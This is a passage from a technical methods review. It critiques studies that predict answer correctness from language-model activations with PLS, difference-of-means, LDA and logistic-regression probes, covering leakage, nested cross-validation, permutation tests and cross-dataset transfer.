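One study, which used model weights rather than activations, shows how a PLS fit can look convincing without a held-out test. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how a model's weights change during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the checkpoint's and extracted the leading direction of the difference, a vector of length 1. They used one-component PLS to predict each checkpoint's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from this vector.

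They report an average R² of 0.914, with values close to 1 for some matrices. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the prediction explains. They conclude that the leading direction evolves almost linearly and is strongly connected to reasoning performance.

This R² is not held out. According to the formulas in their appendix, they standardise the vectors from all T checkpoints, fit PLS and the final regression on all of them, and compute R² on the same T checkpoints. The calculation for noise applies here as well. If the vectors were independent noise with effective dimension D, one-component PLS would have an expected R² of about

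D / (D + T).

With D = 1,000 and 100 checkpoints, that is 0.91.

Each checkpoint builds on the last, so a random walk is a fairer comparison. Suppose that at each checkpoint the weight difference takes an independent random step in a very large number of dimensions, while accuracy rises linearly for unrelated reasons. If we rescale each vector to length 1, as Cai and colleagues do, one-component PLS gives an R² of about 0.95. Standardising the columns should raise it slightly. Any two quantities that change steadily over training can produce a high R², so the reported values are not evidence that these directions drive the gains in reasoning.

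Cai and colleagues also tested extrapolation with their method, AlphaRL. It fits PLS only on checkpoints from the first part of training, calculates the weight change that should give the target accuracy, and adds this change to the original model. They then measured how well the resulting model reasons. Because the fit uses accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, the five other benchmarks give the cleanest evidence. The table gives average accuracy on those five for Qwen3-8B, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms.

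| Algorithm | After 40% of training | After 40%, with AlphaRL | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 39.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 39.9 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| RLOO | 41.2 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

The extrapolation closes the whole gap for DAPO, half for GRPO and 40% for RLOO. This is much better evidence than R², because we wouldn't expect moving a model in a random direction to improve it.

This result doesn't show that PLS is responsible for the improvement, however. The early weight change may already point in a useful direction, and making it larger might help just as much. Enlarging the early change without using accuracy would test this. Cai and colleagues also set the target to a relative accuracy of 1, and elsewhere they define relative accuracy as the ratio of a model's accuracy to that of the fully trained model. If the same definition applies here, the method uses one number that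 is available only after training.

### A safe procedure

A researcher can avoid all four problems by treating everything that learns from the data as part of the probe, and repeating all of it whenever the training data change. For a correctness probe, the steps are:

1. Split the answers into folds grouped by question, and set one fold aside for testing.
2. Compute the means and standard deviations from the training rows, and use them to scale the activations.
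3. Fit PLS on the scaled training rows.
4. Choose K, and the layer if it is not already fixed, by grouped cross-validation within the training rows. Each inner training part needs its own scaling and its own PLS fit.
5. With the chosen settings, refit the scaling and PLS on all the training rows, and fit the probe on the resulting scores.
6. Apply the stored scaling, projection and probe to the test fold, and compute the AUC once.
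7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with permuted labels.

Rotating the test fold and averaging the AUCs turns steps 1 to 6 into nested cross-validation, also called double cross-validation. *Double-check*, a paper on validating PLS classifiers in metabolomics, discusses this method and permutation testing, and criticises the inconsistent ways researchers optimise and assess their models.

The number of components, K, selected in the inner folds may differ between rounds, for example three in one and five in another. This is acceptable because nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of K, works on new questions. If K varies widely, the data don't determine it very well.

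The requirement in step 6 to run the test only once is the hardest part to follow in practice. A researcher who sees a disappointing AUC, changes the layer or the penalty, and runs the test again has started using the test folds to choose settings. The simplest protection is to set aside some questions until all the decisions are final, if the dataset is large enough.

The extra computation is modest. PLS extracts its components in sequence, so a single fit with 16 components also gives the components for every smaller K. With five outer folds, three inner folds and a fixed layer, one run takes 20 PLS fits, and 99 permutations bring the total to 2,000.

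### Permuting the labels through the whole pipeline

Permuting the labels breaks any link between activations and correctness, so a sound pipeline should have an average AUC of about 0.5 on permuted data. A higher average indicates leakage. For example, with D = 100 and n = 100, fitting PLS on all the answers before cross-validating the probe would give an average AUC of about 0.92 for permuted labels as well as real ones.

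The permuted runs also give a p-value, as in Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's permutation test. Their test checks whether a PLS component predicts anything, while the test here covers every step, including the choice of layer and classifier.

Both uses depend on repeating the entire pipeline. If the researcher permutes the labels but keeps the K and layer chosen with the real ones, the real result looks more exceptional than it is, because those settings were selected to score well on the real labels only. Keeping the original projection and retraining only the classifier is worse, because the projection itself was fitted to the real labels, not the permuted ones.

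As with the pairs of answers discussed earlier, the permutation has to preserve the structure of the data, so all paraphrases of an answer must receive the same new label. Shuffling the labels of the 8,170 paraphrased rows individually would give near-copies different labels. The permuted AUC would then be about 0.5 even with a random split of the rows, and the researcher would miss the leak. Shuffling the labels by answer would give an AUC of about 0.78 under the assumptions above, which would reveal the leak.

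A permutation test can't detect a confound. If correct answers tend to be longer, shuffling the labels also removes their link to length, so the probe trained on the real labels will pass the test even if it measures only length.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a related check for probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Their control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears in the training and test data. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

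Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have learned the task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the activations. They found that popular probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. They also found that dropout, a common way to regularize neural-network probes, did not improve selectivity, but other regularization methods did.

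A control task differs from an ordinary permutation test because the same random labels apply in the training and test sets. It measures how much a probe could gain by recognising items it saw in training, so it is informative only if some items recur in the test set. In a dataset of true and false statements about cities, for example, each city could receive a random label that applies to every statement about it. If a PLS probe predicts these labels well on held-out statements, it can identify cities, and part of its performance on the real labels might come from that ability. As with permuted labels, the researcher has to refit PLS and choose K again for the control labels.

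If the folds are grouped by question and no two questions have much in common, memorising the training questions does not help a probe on the held-out ones. The control task should then give an AUC of about 0.5 and adds little to a permutation test.

### The safeguards in the eleven-model study

Cho and colleagues group their folds by question and fit both the scaling and PLS on the training folds only, so their main AUCs don't contain the kind of inflation that produces an AUC of 0.92 from noise.

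They also show how large that inflation would have been. In the paraphrase experiment on Qwen2-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.998 on its training answers and 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. Cho and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that some features are specific to the wording. A simpler explanation is that the probe wasn't trained on the test questions. With eight components, the AUC for this model on new questions with the original wording is about 0.91, so paraphrasing doesn't seem to have lowered the AUC.

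Their choice of layer and K is less well protected against leakage. They select both by the cross-validated test AUC, which is better than using the training AUC but biases the test AUC upwards if it is also the reported result. They are therefore mistaken in arguing that this prevents leakage because they don't use the training AUC.

To check for this bias, they ran nested cross-validation on two models and compared it with standard cross-validation at K = 8. The table's last column comes from their comparison of 1, 5 and 8 components. That comparison seems to use the same runs, because its AUCs for K = 8 are identical to those in the check.

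| Model | Nested | Standard, K = 8 | Standard, best of K = 1, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.786 |

Cho and colleagues subtract the nested AUC from the AUC for K = 8, get 0.005 and −0.026, and conclude that their reported AUCs are unbiased. But they did not select K = 8 by its score in this comparison, so it contains no selection bias. The differences show only whether choosing K works better than always using eight components. For GPT-2-Large, choosing K clearly works better because eight components are too many, as the component sweep showed.

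The relevant measure of optimism from selecting K is the difference between the AUC of the best K and the nested AUC on the same folds. It is about 0.011 for Qwen2-7B and −0.002 for GPT-2-Large. Both are small compared with the standard deviation between folds, which is 0.04 to 0.05, so selecting K probably did little harm, although the published check doesn't establish this.

The check has two more limitations. Cho and colleagues say it covers both layer and dimension, but the detailed protocol lists only the number of components as a setting searched. If the layer was already fixed, the check can't detect any optimism from choosing it. The inner folds were also balanced by label but not grouped by question, so the two answers to a question could fall on opposite sides of an inner split. This doesn't inflate the nested AUC, because the outer test questions remain unseen, but it could lead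 to a worse choice of K. It might explain why the inner cross-validation selected 5 to 8 components for GPT-2-Large, when the main sweep peaks at 3.

Cho and colleagues do not report a run with permuted labels or a control task. Permuting the labels within questions and repeating the search over layers and components would measure the remaining bias for all eleven models and take little compute. An AUC of 0.9 on several hundred grouped questions is far too high for selection alone to explain, so the test would probably not overturn the main result. It would be more useful for judging small differences, such as the gains of a few hundredths from PLS over a difference of means without any projection.

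## How PLS compares with simpler ways of finding a correctness direction

PLS regression, LDA, logistic regression and the difference of means all score an answer by its position along a single direction in activation space. All except the difference of means adjust for how activations vary within each class, and they differ mainly in how they keep that adjustment from fitting noise.

### What each method optimises

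| Method | What it maximises | Main settings | When it should do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Gap between the class means, for a direction of fixed length | Scaling of the activations | Labels are scarce, or the noise is similar in all directions |
| LDA | Squared gap divided by the variance within classes | Amount of shrinkage, if any | There are many more answers than dimensions, and the noise is correlated |
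| PCA, then logistic regression | Variance, then the likelihood of the labels | Number of components, penalty | Correctness varies along high-variance axes |
| Logistic regression on all dimensions | Likelihood of the labels, minus a penalty on squared weights | Strength of the penalty | The signal is spread over many axes |
| PLS | Covariance with the label, one component at a time | Number of components, scaling | Most of the noise to cancel lies along a few high-variance directions |

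Penalised logistic regression is closer to the difference of means than it looks. Its fitted weights satisfy

w = C × Σ (yi − pi) xi,

where xi is the activation of answer i, yi is its 0/1 label, pi is the predicted probability that it is correct, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. If C is tiny, the weights stay near zero and every pi is close to the overall share of correct answers. The sum is then X'y, which is proportional to the difference of means. Relaxing the penalty lets the classifier adjust for variation within the classes.

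LDA behaves the same way if we add a multiple of the identity matrix to the within-class covariance matrix before inverting it, which is called shrinkage. With enough shrinkage, the LDA direction also becomes the difference of means. PLS starts from that direction at K = 1 and moves away from it in discrete steps as K increases, while the other two methods move continuously. There is no general reason to expect the three methods to differ much if a researcher tunes them equally carefully.

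Unlike the other methods, PCA doesn't start from the difference of means. Its one practical advantage is that a researcher can fit it on any number of unlabelled texts and save the labels for the classifier. Cho and colleagues state that PLS beats unsupervised reduction in all eleven models, but the appendices they cite for this give no AUC for PCA. Their unsupervised baselines are single features, such as the length of the activation vector, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.62. These don't show how well a classifier trained on principal components would do.

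### Results for nine models

Cho and colleagues compared several of these methods on TruthfulQA, using five-fold grouped cross-validation. The table lists the models by the length of their activations.

| Model | Dimensions | LDA | Difference of means, standardised | Linear probe | Eight PLS components, centroid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.549 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 1,024 | 0.583 | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
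| GPT-2-Large | 1,280 | 0.613 | 0.746 | 0.755 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.730 | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.765 | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.734 | 0.808 | 0.859 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.912 | 0.924 |

The difference-of-means direction scores between 0.72 and 0.91, and eight PLS components add 0.034 to 0.081, or 0.057 on average. Cho and colleagues use this baseline to argue that PLS doesn't create the gap between the class means, and the gap does exist on held-out questions without any projection.

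However, the difference-of-means baseline is mathematically equivalent to one-component PLS. Cho and colleagues also report one-component PLS in another table, and its AUC equals the difference-of-means AUC to three decimal places for all nine models. The comparison is therefore between one PLS component and eight, and the classifier also changes.

They describe the baseline as using the raw residual stream, but the range of 0.72 to 0.91 depends on standardising each dimension. They also report the unscaled version for five models:

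| Model | Unscaled | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.469 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.729 | 0.746 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.857 | 0.871 |

For GPT-2, standardising raises the AUC by 0.25, more than four times the gain from then adding eight PLS components. In the other four models, standardising raises it by less than 0.02. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure on unscaled GPT-2 data to a few dimensions with very large values, as in the earlier example with one dominant dimension.

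### PLS against a penalised linear probe

The linear probe is the more important comparison, because a researcher who doesn't use PLS would probably use penalised logistic regression on the full activations. Cho and colleagues define their probe, labelled "Linear Probe" in the published table, as a logistic regression on the activation itself. It beats the difference of means by 0.042 on average, which is about three quarters of the gain PLS makes over the same baseline, and it needs no projection. PLS with eight components and the centroid rule beats the probe by 0.015 on average. Its lead is about 0.03 for GPT-2-Large and Gemma-2-2B and practically zero for Llama-3.2-3B, and the probe is slightly ahead for Qwen2-7B.

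Part of that lead may come from the penalty setting. Cho and colleagues fix C at 0.1 for every model, but a stronger penalty may suit a probe with thousands of weights and only about a thousand training answers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used cross-validation to choose C from five values between 0.001 and 10. The combination of layer and penalty chosen most often had C = 0.001, the strongest penalty available and 100 times stronger than 0.1. His data and model are different, so the best value for TruthfulQA may differ. A fair test would tune C inside the training folds as carefully as K, but Cho and colleagues don't report one.

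Differences of a few hundredths are also hard to interpret because the reported AUCs vary between experiments. For Mistral-7B with five PLS components, three tables list AUCs of 0.902, 0.924 and 0.930. Comparisons within one table are safer, since the methods probably share the same folds. The headline probe AUCs, which run from 0.80 to 0.97, exceed the best result of the main component sweep in nine of the eleven models, but this doesn't show that PLS does harm, because the two sets of results come from different experiments.

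PLS may still be preferable because a handful of coordinates is easier to plot, store and intervene on than several thousand. For detecting correct answers on the same dataset, though, these results support only a small advantage over an ordinary probe, and tuning the probe might remove it.

### The centroid rule on PLS scores

After fitting PLS, a researcher still needs a classifier for the K scores. Cho and colleagues find that the centroid rule does as well as logistic regression. In one comparison using eight components, the centroid rule had a higher AUC on seven of nine models, tied on one and was 0.003 lower on the other. Its largest advantage was 0.020, on GPT-2-Large.

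The centroid rule learns only two averages, so it may seem surprising that it can beat a trained classifier. The PLS formulas give a likely reason. Let gk be the gap between the class means on score k. Since t'y is proportional to this gap, and the label coefficient is q = y't / (t't),

gk ∝ qk × (tk'tk).

The centroid rule, with squared distances, ranks answers by g1t1 + g2t2 + … + gKtK, while PLS regression ranks them by q1t1 + q2t2 + … + qKtK. The centroid rule therefore multiplies each component's regression weight by the variance of its score. Later scores usually have smaller variances, so the rule gives later components less influence. This adds shrinkage without adding a parameter to tune.

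In that case, the centroid rule should help most when K is too large, and the published results fit this. With eight components, it beats logistic regression by 0.021 for GPT-2 and 0.024 for GPT-2-Large, both of which peaked at three components in the main sweep. Its lead is 0.005 or less for Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and both small Llama models. When logistic regression uses five components instead, the centroid rule with eight loses almost all of its advantage, leading by only 0.002 on average and trailing in four models.

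Cho and colleagues instead say that the centroid boundary is optimal because the two classes are roughly normal with a shared covariance inside the subspace. But the best boundary under a shared covariance is the LDA boundary, which matches the centroid boundary only in special cases, such as when the noise has equal variance in every direction. PLS scores don't generally have equal variances.

In practice, the choice of classifier made little difference on Qwen2-7B with eight components:

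| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.910 |
| Centroid rule | 0.913 |
| LDA | 0.913 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.921 |
| Two centroids per class | 0.886 |
| Three centroids per class | 0.897 |

Quadratic discriminant analysis, which estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, has the highest AUC, contrary to Cho and colleagues' claim that the centroid rule is the best of the classifiers tested. The standard deviation across folds is about 0.04, so the order of the top four could easily change with new data. Using several centroids per class gives lower results, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that each class forms a single cluster. The results could also be lower because splitting a class leaves fewer answers for estimating each centroid.

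They also say that all the geometric classifiers they tried are within 0.02 of the linear probe. This is true of the centroid rule and of Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts the distance to each centroid for the covariance. But the nearest-convex-hull method trails the probe by 0.051 for Qwen2-1.5B and by more than 0.03 for several other models.

### How many labels the centroid rule needs

Cho and colleagues varied the number of labelled answers for Qwen2-7B, fitting both the eight-component projection and the classifier on only those answers.

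| Labelled answers | Centroid rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

The two classifiers are practically tied up to 100 labels, and the centroid rule is ahead at 200 and 400. Cho and colleagues suggest that it does better because a mean takes fewer labels to estimate than a separating hyperplane. If that were the only reason, the centroid rule's advantage would be largest with the fewest labels, but it appears only at 200 and 400. With 10 labels, eight components fit the training labels almost exactly, so both classifiers use the same overfitted projection.

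The experiment doesn't test a difference of means without PLS, which would be the most useful comparison when there are few labels. Ten labels can't determine eight components well, and one component might have done better.

Results for GPT-2 with five components are similar. The centroid rule has an AUC of 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25, 0.76 with 100 and 0.78 with 200, and logistic regression's AUC is at most 0.01 lower. With 25 labels, about 70% of the full-data improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5) is recovered. Cho and colleagues report 90% because they divide by the full-data AUC without subtracting 0.5 from both values.

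### Why LDA falls so far behind

LDA has the lowest AUC in all nine models. Five PLS components with logistic regression beat it by 0.076 to 0.217, and even the difference of means does better. Cho and colleagues explain this by saying that LDA is sensitive to differences between the class covariances and that it can find only one direction when there are two classes.

Using only one direction can't explain the deficit, because the difference of means is also a single direction. A logistic regression on five PLS scores also reduces to a single direction when we translate its weights back into activation space.

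Unequal covariances are not a convincing explanation either. Suppose activations are normally distributed within each class, with covariance matrices C1 for correct answers and C0 for incorrect ones, and let g be the difference of means. The AUC of a direction w is then

Φ(w·g / √(w'(C1 + C0)w)).

The direction that maximises this is (C1 + C0)⁻¹g. When the classes are equally large, as in TruthfulQA's pairs, the within-class covariance matrix is V = (C1 + C0)/2, so V⁻¹g points the same way. LDA therefore finds the linear direction with the best AUC even if the covariances differ, provided it has enough data to estimate them. This result could fail if the activations are strongly non-normal.

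Estimation error is a much more likely cause. V has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, about 295,000 for GPT-2 and 6.4 million for Qwen2-7B. Cho and colleagues use at most 1,280 answers per dataset, which leaves at most 1,024 for training in each fold. In eight of the nine models, the number of training answers is no more than the number of dimensions, so V has no inverse and software has to use a substitute such as the pseudoinverse. Even when V has an inverse, its smallest estimated variances tend to be far too small. Dividing by them gives large weights to directions whose variance looks small only by chance.

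The earlier example of a weak signal spread over 768 independent dimensions shows how much damage this can do. Both classes have the same covariance matrix there, so a difference in covariance can't affect the result. The approximate AUCs on new answers are as follows:

| Training answers | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
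| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

LDA does worst when the number of answers is close to the number of dimensions, and between 640 and 800 answers it gets worse as labels are added. Statisticians call this rise and fall in error double descent. LDA can't beat the difference of means in this example because the noise is the same in every direction, so there is nothing to correct. With correlated noise and thousands of labels, it would do better than the difference of means, as in the two-feature example.

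On Qwen2-7B, LDA has a published AUC of 0.840 on all 3,584 dimensions but 0.913 on eight PLS scores, which is level with the other classifiers. These results suggest that LDA did worse on the full activations because they have so many dimensions. However, the class covariances might differ more outside those eight dimensions, which could also lower LDA's AUC, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause.

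LDA's deficit also varies with the number of activation dimensions. LDA trails the difference of means by 0.170 for GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and the gap shrinks steadily to 0.068 for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3,072. For the two models with the most dimensions, the gaps are 0.002 and 0.066. This pattern fits double descent, in which results are worst when the number of dimensions is about equal to the number of training answers. The three GPT-2 models have the largest deficits, so something else about that family may also contribute.

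Adding shrinkage to LDA would directly test whether estimation error explains its low scores. If it does, LDA with shrinkage, which scikit-learn can set automatically, should recover most of the lost AUC on the full activations. Until someone runs that test, the low scores are evidence against inverting a badly estimated covariance matrix, but little evidence about PLS in particular. Brereton and Lloyd showed that PLS with all its components becomes LDA when the classes are the same size, so PLS needs to stop at fewer components to avoid the same problem.

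### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

Several studies have found a usable correctness signal without PLS. They use different tasks, labels and token positions, so we can't rank their AUCs against each other or against the TruthfulQA results.

Di Cicco asked whether a model's activations can be used to predict if it is about to write correct code. He gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and labelled each first attempt by whether it passed the task's unit tests. The model solved 178 of the tasks. He took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

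His probe standardises the 2,560 dimensions, keeps enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and fits a penalised logistic regression. He chose the layer and the penalty by nested cross-validation. The average AUC over 50 random splits was 0.881.

Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco also tested prompt length as a predictor. A logistic regression on length alone had an AUC of 0.657, and none of three nonlinear models did better. He then removed the linear effect of length from every activation dimension, fitting this correction on the training tasks only. The probe still had an AUC of 0.842.

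He gives 95% intervals of about ±0.01 for these averages. If he computed them without the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits, the interval for the main result should be about ±0.03 instead of ±0.008. The wider interval wouldn't change the comparison, because the gap between 0.842 and 0.657 is far larger.

PCA probably contributes little to the result. It can produce up to 354 components from the 355 training tasks, and a 95% threshold may keep a large share of them. The strong penalty probably does more to prevent overfitting. PLS could replace PCA in this pipeline without any other change, and the comparison would be easy to run because Di Cicco has released his code and data.

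### A mean direction from fifty questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a difference of means from only fifty questions. For each question, they rescaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences to get the direction and chose the layer using a validation set. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the candidate with the highest score along the direction.

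The experiments used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 45–80%, compared with 35–48% for choosing the answer the model assigns the highest probability. With a direction fitted to TruthfulQA questions, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the same 200 activations, four for each question. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the mean direction's in every case. Comparing the mean direction with only one classifier is not enough to support their conclusion that it captures all the information fifty examples can provide. The small difference does fit the general pattern, because 200 activations are too few to estimate how thousands of dimensions vary together, and a penalised classifier stays close to the difference of means when data are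 scarce.

The choice of what to subtract mattered much more than the choice of classifier. Subtracting the activation for an empty answer gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 27.6% on ARC-Challenge, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the activation for a wrong answer gave 66.5%. The direction from the empty answer was more consistent across questions, but it mostly reflected whether there was any answer at all. PLS would have the same problem if its labels separated answered questions from unanswered ones.

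Choosing among candidate answers to the same question is easier than judging an answer alone, because differences between questions cancel out. Armstrong and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-1.5B to score 1,999 separate question-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge. The mean direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own answer probabilities, but they call the direction an unreliable detector on its own.

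The direction also failed to improve free-form answers. Using it to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question gave a correct answer 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most likely answer and 46.7% for perfect selection. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the longer, more varied wording of generated answers. But they fitted the direction on science questions and tested it on trivia, so the change of subject may also have contributed.

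Doubling the number of questions to 100 did not improve accuracy on ARC-Challenge. With 500 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 2 points, so sampling error could have hidden a modest gain.

### What a plateau in the difference of means implies

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used far more data to compute their difference-of-means direction, which predicts correctness from the question alone. They compared it with the classifiers trained on question text and with asking each model for its confidence as a percentage. The direction beat the best of these baselines by 10 to 22 AUC points on questions about the birth years of notable people, and by 4 to 15 points on questions about Olympic medals.

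The direction's performance levelled off at about 2,560 of the 48,540 training questions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models represent correctness along a line. But the plateau could also come from the use of a difference of means. Once both class averages are accurate, more labels can't improve the direction this method finds, even if the noise is strongly correlated and another direction would separate the classes better.

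PLS, LDA or penalised logistic regression can help most here, because 48,540 questions are enough to estimate the within-class covariance across a few thousand dimensions and correct for it. Fitting these methods to the same activations, with the number of labels rising from 160 to 48,540, would show how many labels are needed before the correction improves the results.

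## Whether the directions track correctness: transfer, confounds and interventions

A direction with a high held-out AUC separates correct from incorrect answers on new questions from the same dataset, but it may represent something other than correctness. PLS chooses directions by their covariance with the label, so if correct answers in a dataset also tend to be more specific or less hedged, the direction reflects specificity and hedging too. New questions from the same dataset share those tendencies, so held-out testing can't reveal this confound.

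Suppose activations vary along two independent axes, truth and style, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In dataset A, the class means differ by 1 on truth and by 2 on style. The first PLS component weights style twice as heavily as truth and has an AUC of 0.94 on new answers from A. In dataset B, style is unrelated to correctness, and the same direction has an AUC of 0.62. In dataset C, the style difference has the opposite sign, and the AUC falls to 0.17. A direction along the truth axis alone would have an AUC of 0.76 in all three datasets, so it would look worse than the PLS component on dataset A.

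### Transfer from TruthfulQA to other datasets

Cho and colleagues fitted probes with five PLS components on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They also trained probes jointly on three of the four datasets and tested them on the fourth. The last two columns of the table show the mean AUC over the three datasets other than TruthfulQA.

| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly |
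|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone transfer poorly, with averages from 0.39 to 0.66. PLS probes fitted directly on the other datasets reach 0.61 to 0.96, so those datasets contain a usable signal that the TruthfulQA direction mostly fails to capture.

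The exact averages are uncertain, because a second table lists transfer results for each dataset, and the Qwen2-1.5B results there average 0.647, not 0.532. With the higher figure, the gain from joint training shrinks from 32 points to 20. Mistral-7B's transfer AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds, so its 0.394 may not mean that the direction is reversed.

### Below chance on HaluEval

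Probes trained on TruthfulQA transfer poorly to HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Their AUCs on HaluEval are 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reach 0.98 to 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions have an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that HaluEval has a correctness direction but that it differs from TruthfulQA's, and they exclude HaluEval from their averages.

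That explanation is incomplete, because a direction at right angles to the useful one should give an AUC near 0.5. Even with a cosine of −0.08, a native AUC of 0.99 and equal noise in all directions, the expected AUC is about 0.43, but five of the six models with published results score between 0.18 and 0.33. For these five, the TruthfulQA direction separates HaluEval's answers with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give Llama-3.2-1B an AUC of 0.82.

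Some feature therefore seems to correlate with correct answers in TruthfulQA and with incorrect ones in HaluEval, as style does in datasets A and C. Truth correlates with correct answers in every dataset, so the most likely candidates are features of wording or format. GPT-2's results also suggest that HaluEval contains a cue of this kind. Its native probe has an AUC of 0.977 on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. With 124 million parameters, GPT-2 is probably too small to have learned the answers to nearly all of HaluEval's questions.

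### What joint training can and can't fix

Joint training raises the average to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The toy datasets show how this could work. Pooling A and C cancels the style difference, so the first component points along the truth axis. Its AUC on dataset B is 0.76, compared with 0.62 after training on A alone.

Joint training can also succeed because some of the datasets have similar formats. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice, so a jointly trained probe tested on one has trained on similar material from the other. Training on CommonsenseQA alone and testing on SciQ would show how much this matters, but the published transfer results all start from TruthfulQA. Similar formats can't explain every gain, however. On FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, the published gains imply that joint training raised the AUC by about 49 points for Mistral-7B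 and 14 for Qwen2-7B, but slightly lowered it for Llama-3.2-3B.

The GPT-2 models gain at most 5 points. Cho and colleagues point out that their smallest models are also their only base models, so they can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference. GPT-2 also has little to gain on SciQ and CommonsenseQA, where even its native probes are barely better than chance.

### Why five dimensions transfer better than 3,584

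For Qwen2-7B, five PLS components transferred better than a probe on the full activations.

| Test dataset | All 3,584 dimensions | Five PLS components |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Cho and colleagues suggest that PLS discards variation specific to TruthfulQA and keeps a signal common to all the datasets. But PLS is fitted only on TruthfulQA, so it can't separate the common part of the signal from the rest. A style difference as large as the one in dataset A would dominate the first PLS component.

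A more likely explanation is shrinkage. PLS with few components avoids large weights on low-variance directions, which may separate the training answers only by chance and so may not separate the answers in another dataset. A stronger penalty, or the difference of means alone, might transfer just as well. This comparison tests neither alternative and covers only one model.

### From supplied answers to generated ones

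The results so far come from answers that the researchers supplied, but a detector in use would have to judge the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues generated answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions with Qwen2-7B, then graded them both by keyword overlap with reference answers and by having Qwen2-7B judge them. The two methods often gave different grades, so the researchers reported no AUC.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a program can check the chosen letter. On CommonsenseQA, the centroid rule on five PLS components had an AUC of 0.957 for 242 supplied answers and 0.688 for 199 generated ones. The second AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so sampling error can't explain the drop, and the detector still does better than chance on generated answers.

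One possible reason for the drop is that the direction partly reflects which answers the model prefers. Supplied wrong answers include many that the model would never choose, so preference easily distinguishes these from correct answers. When the model generates the answers, it has preferred all of them, right or wrong, so preference is much less useful for telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

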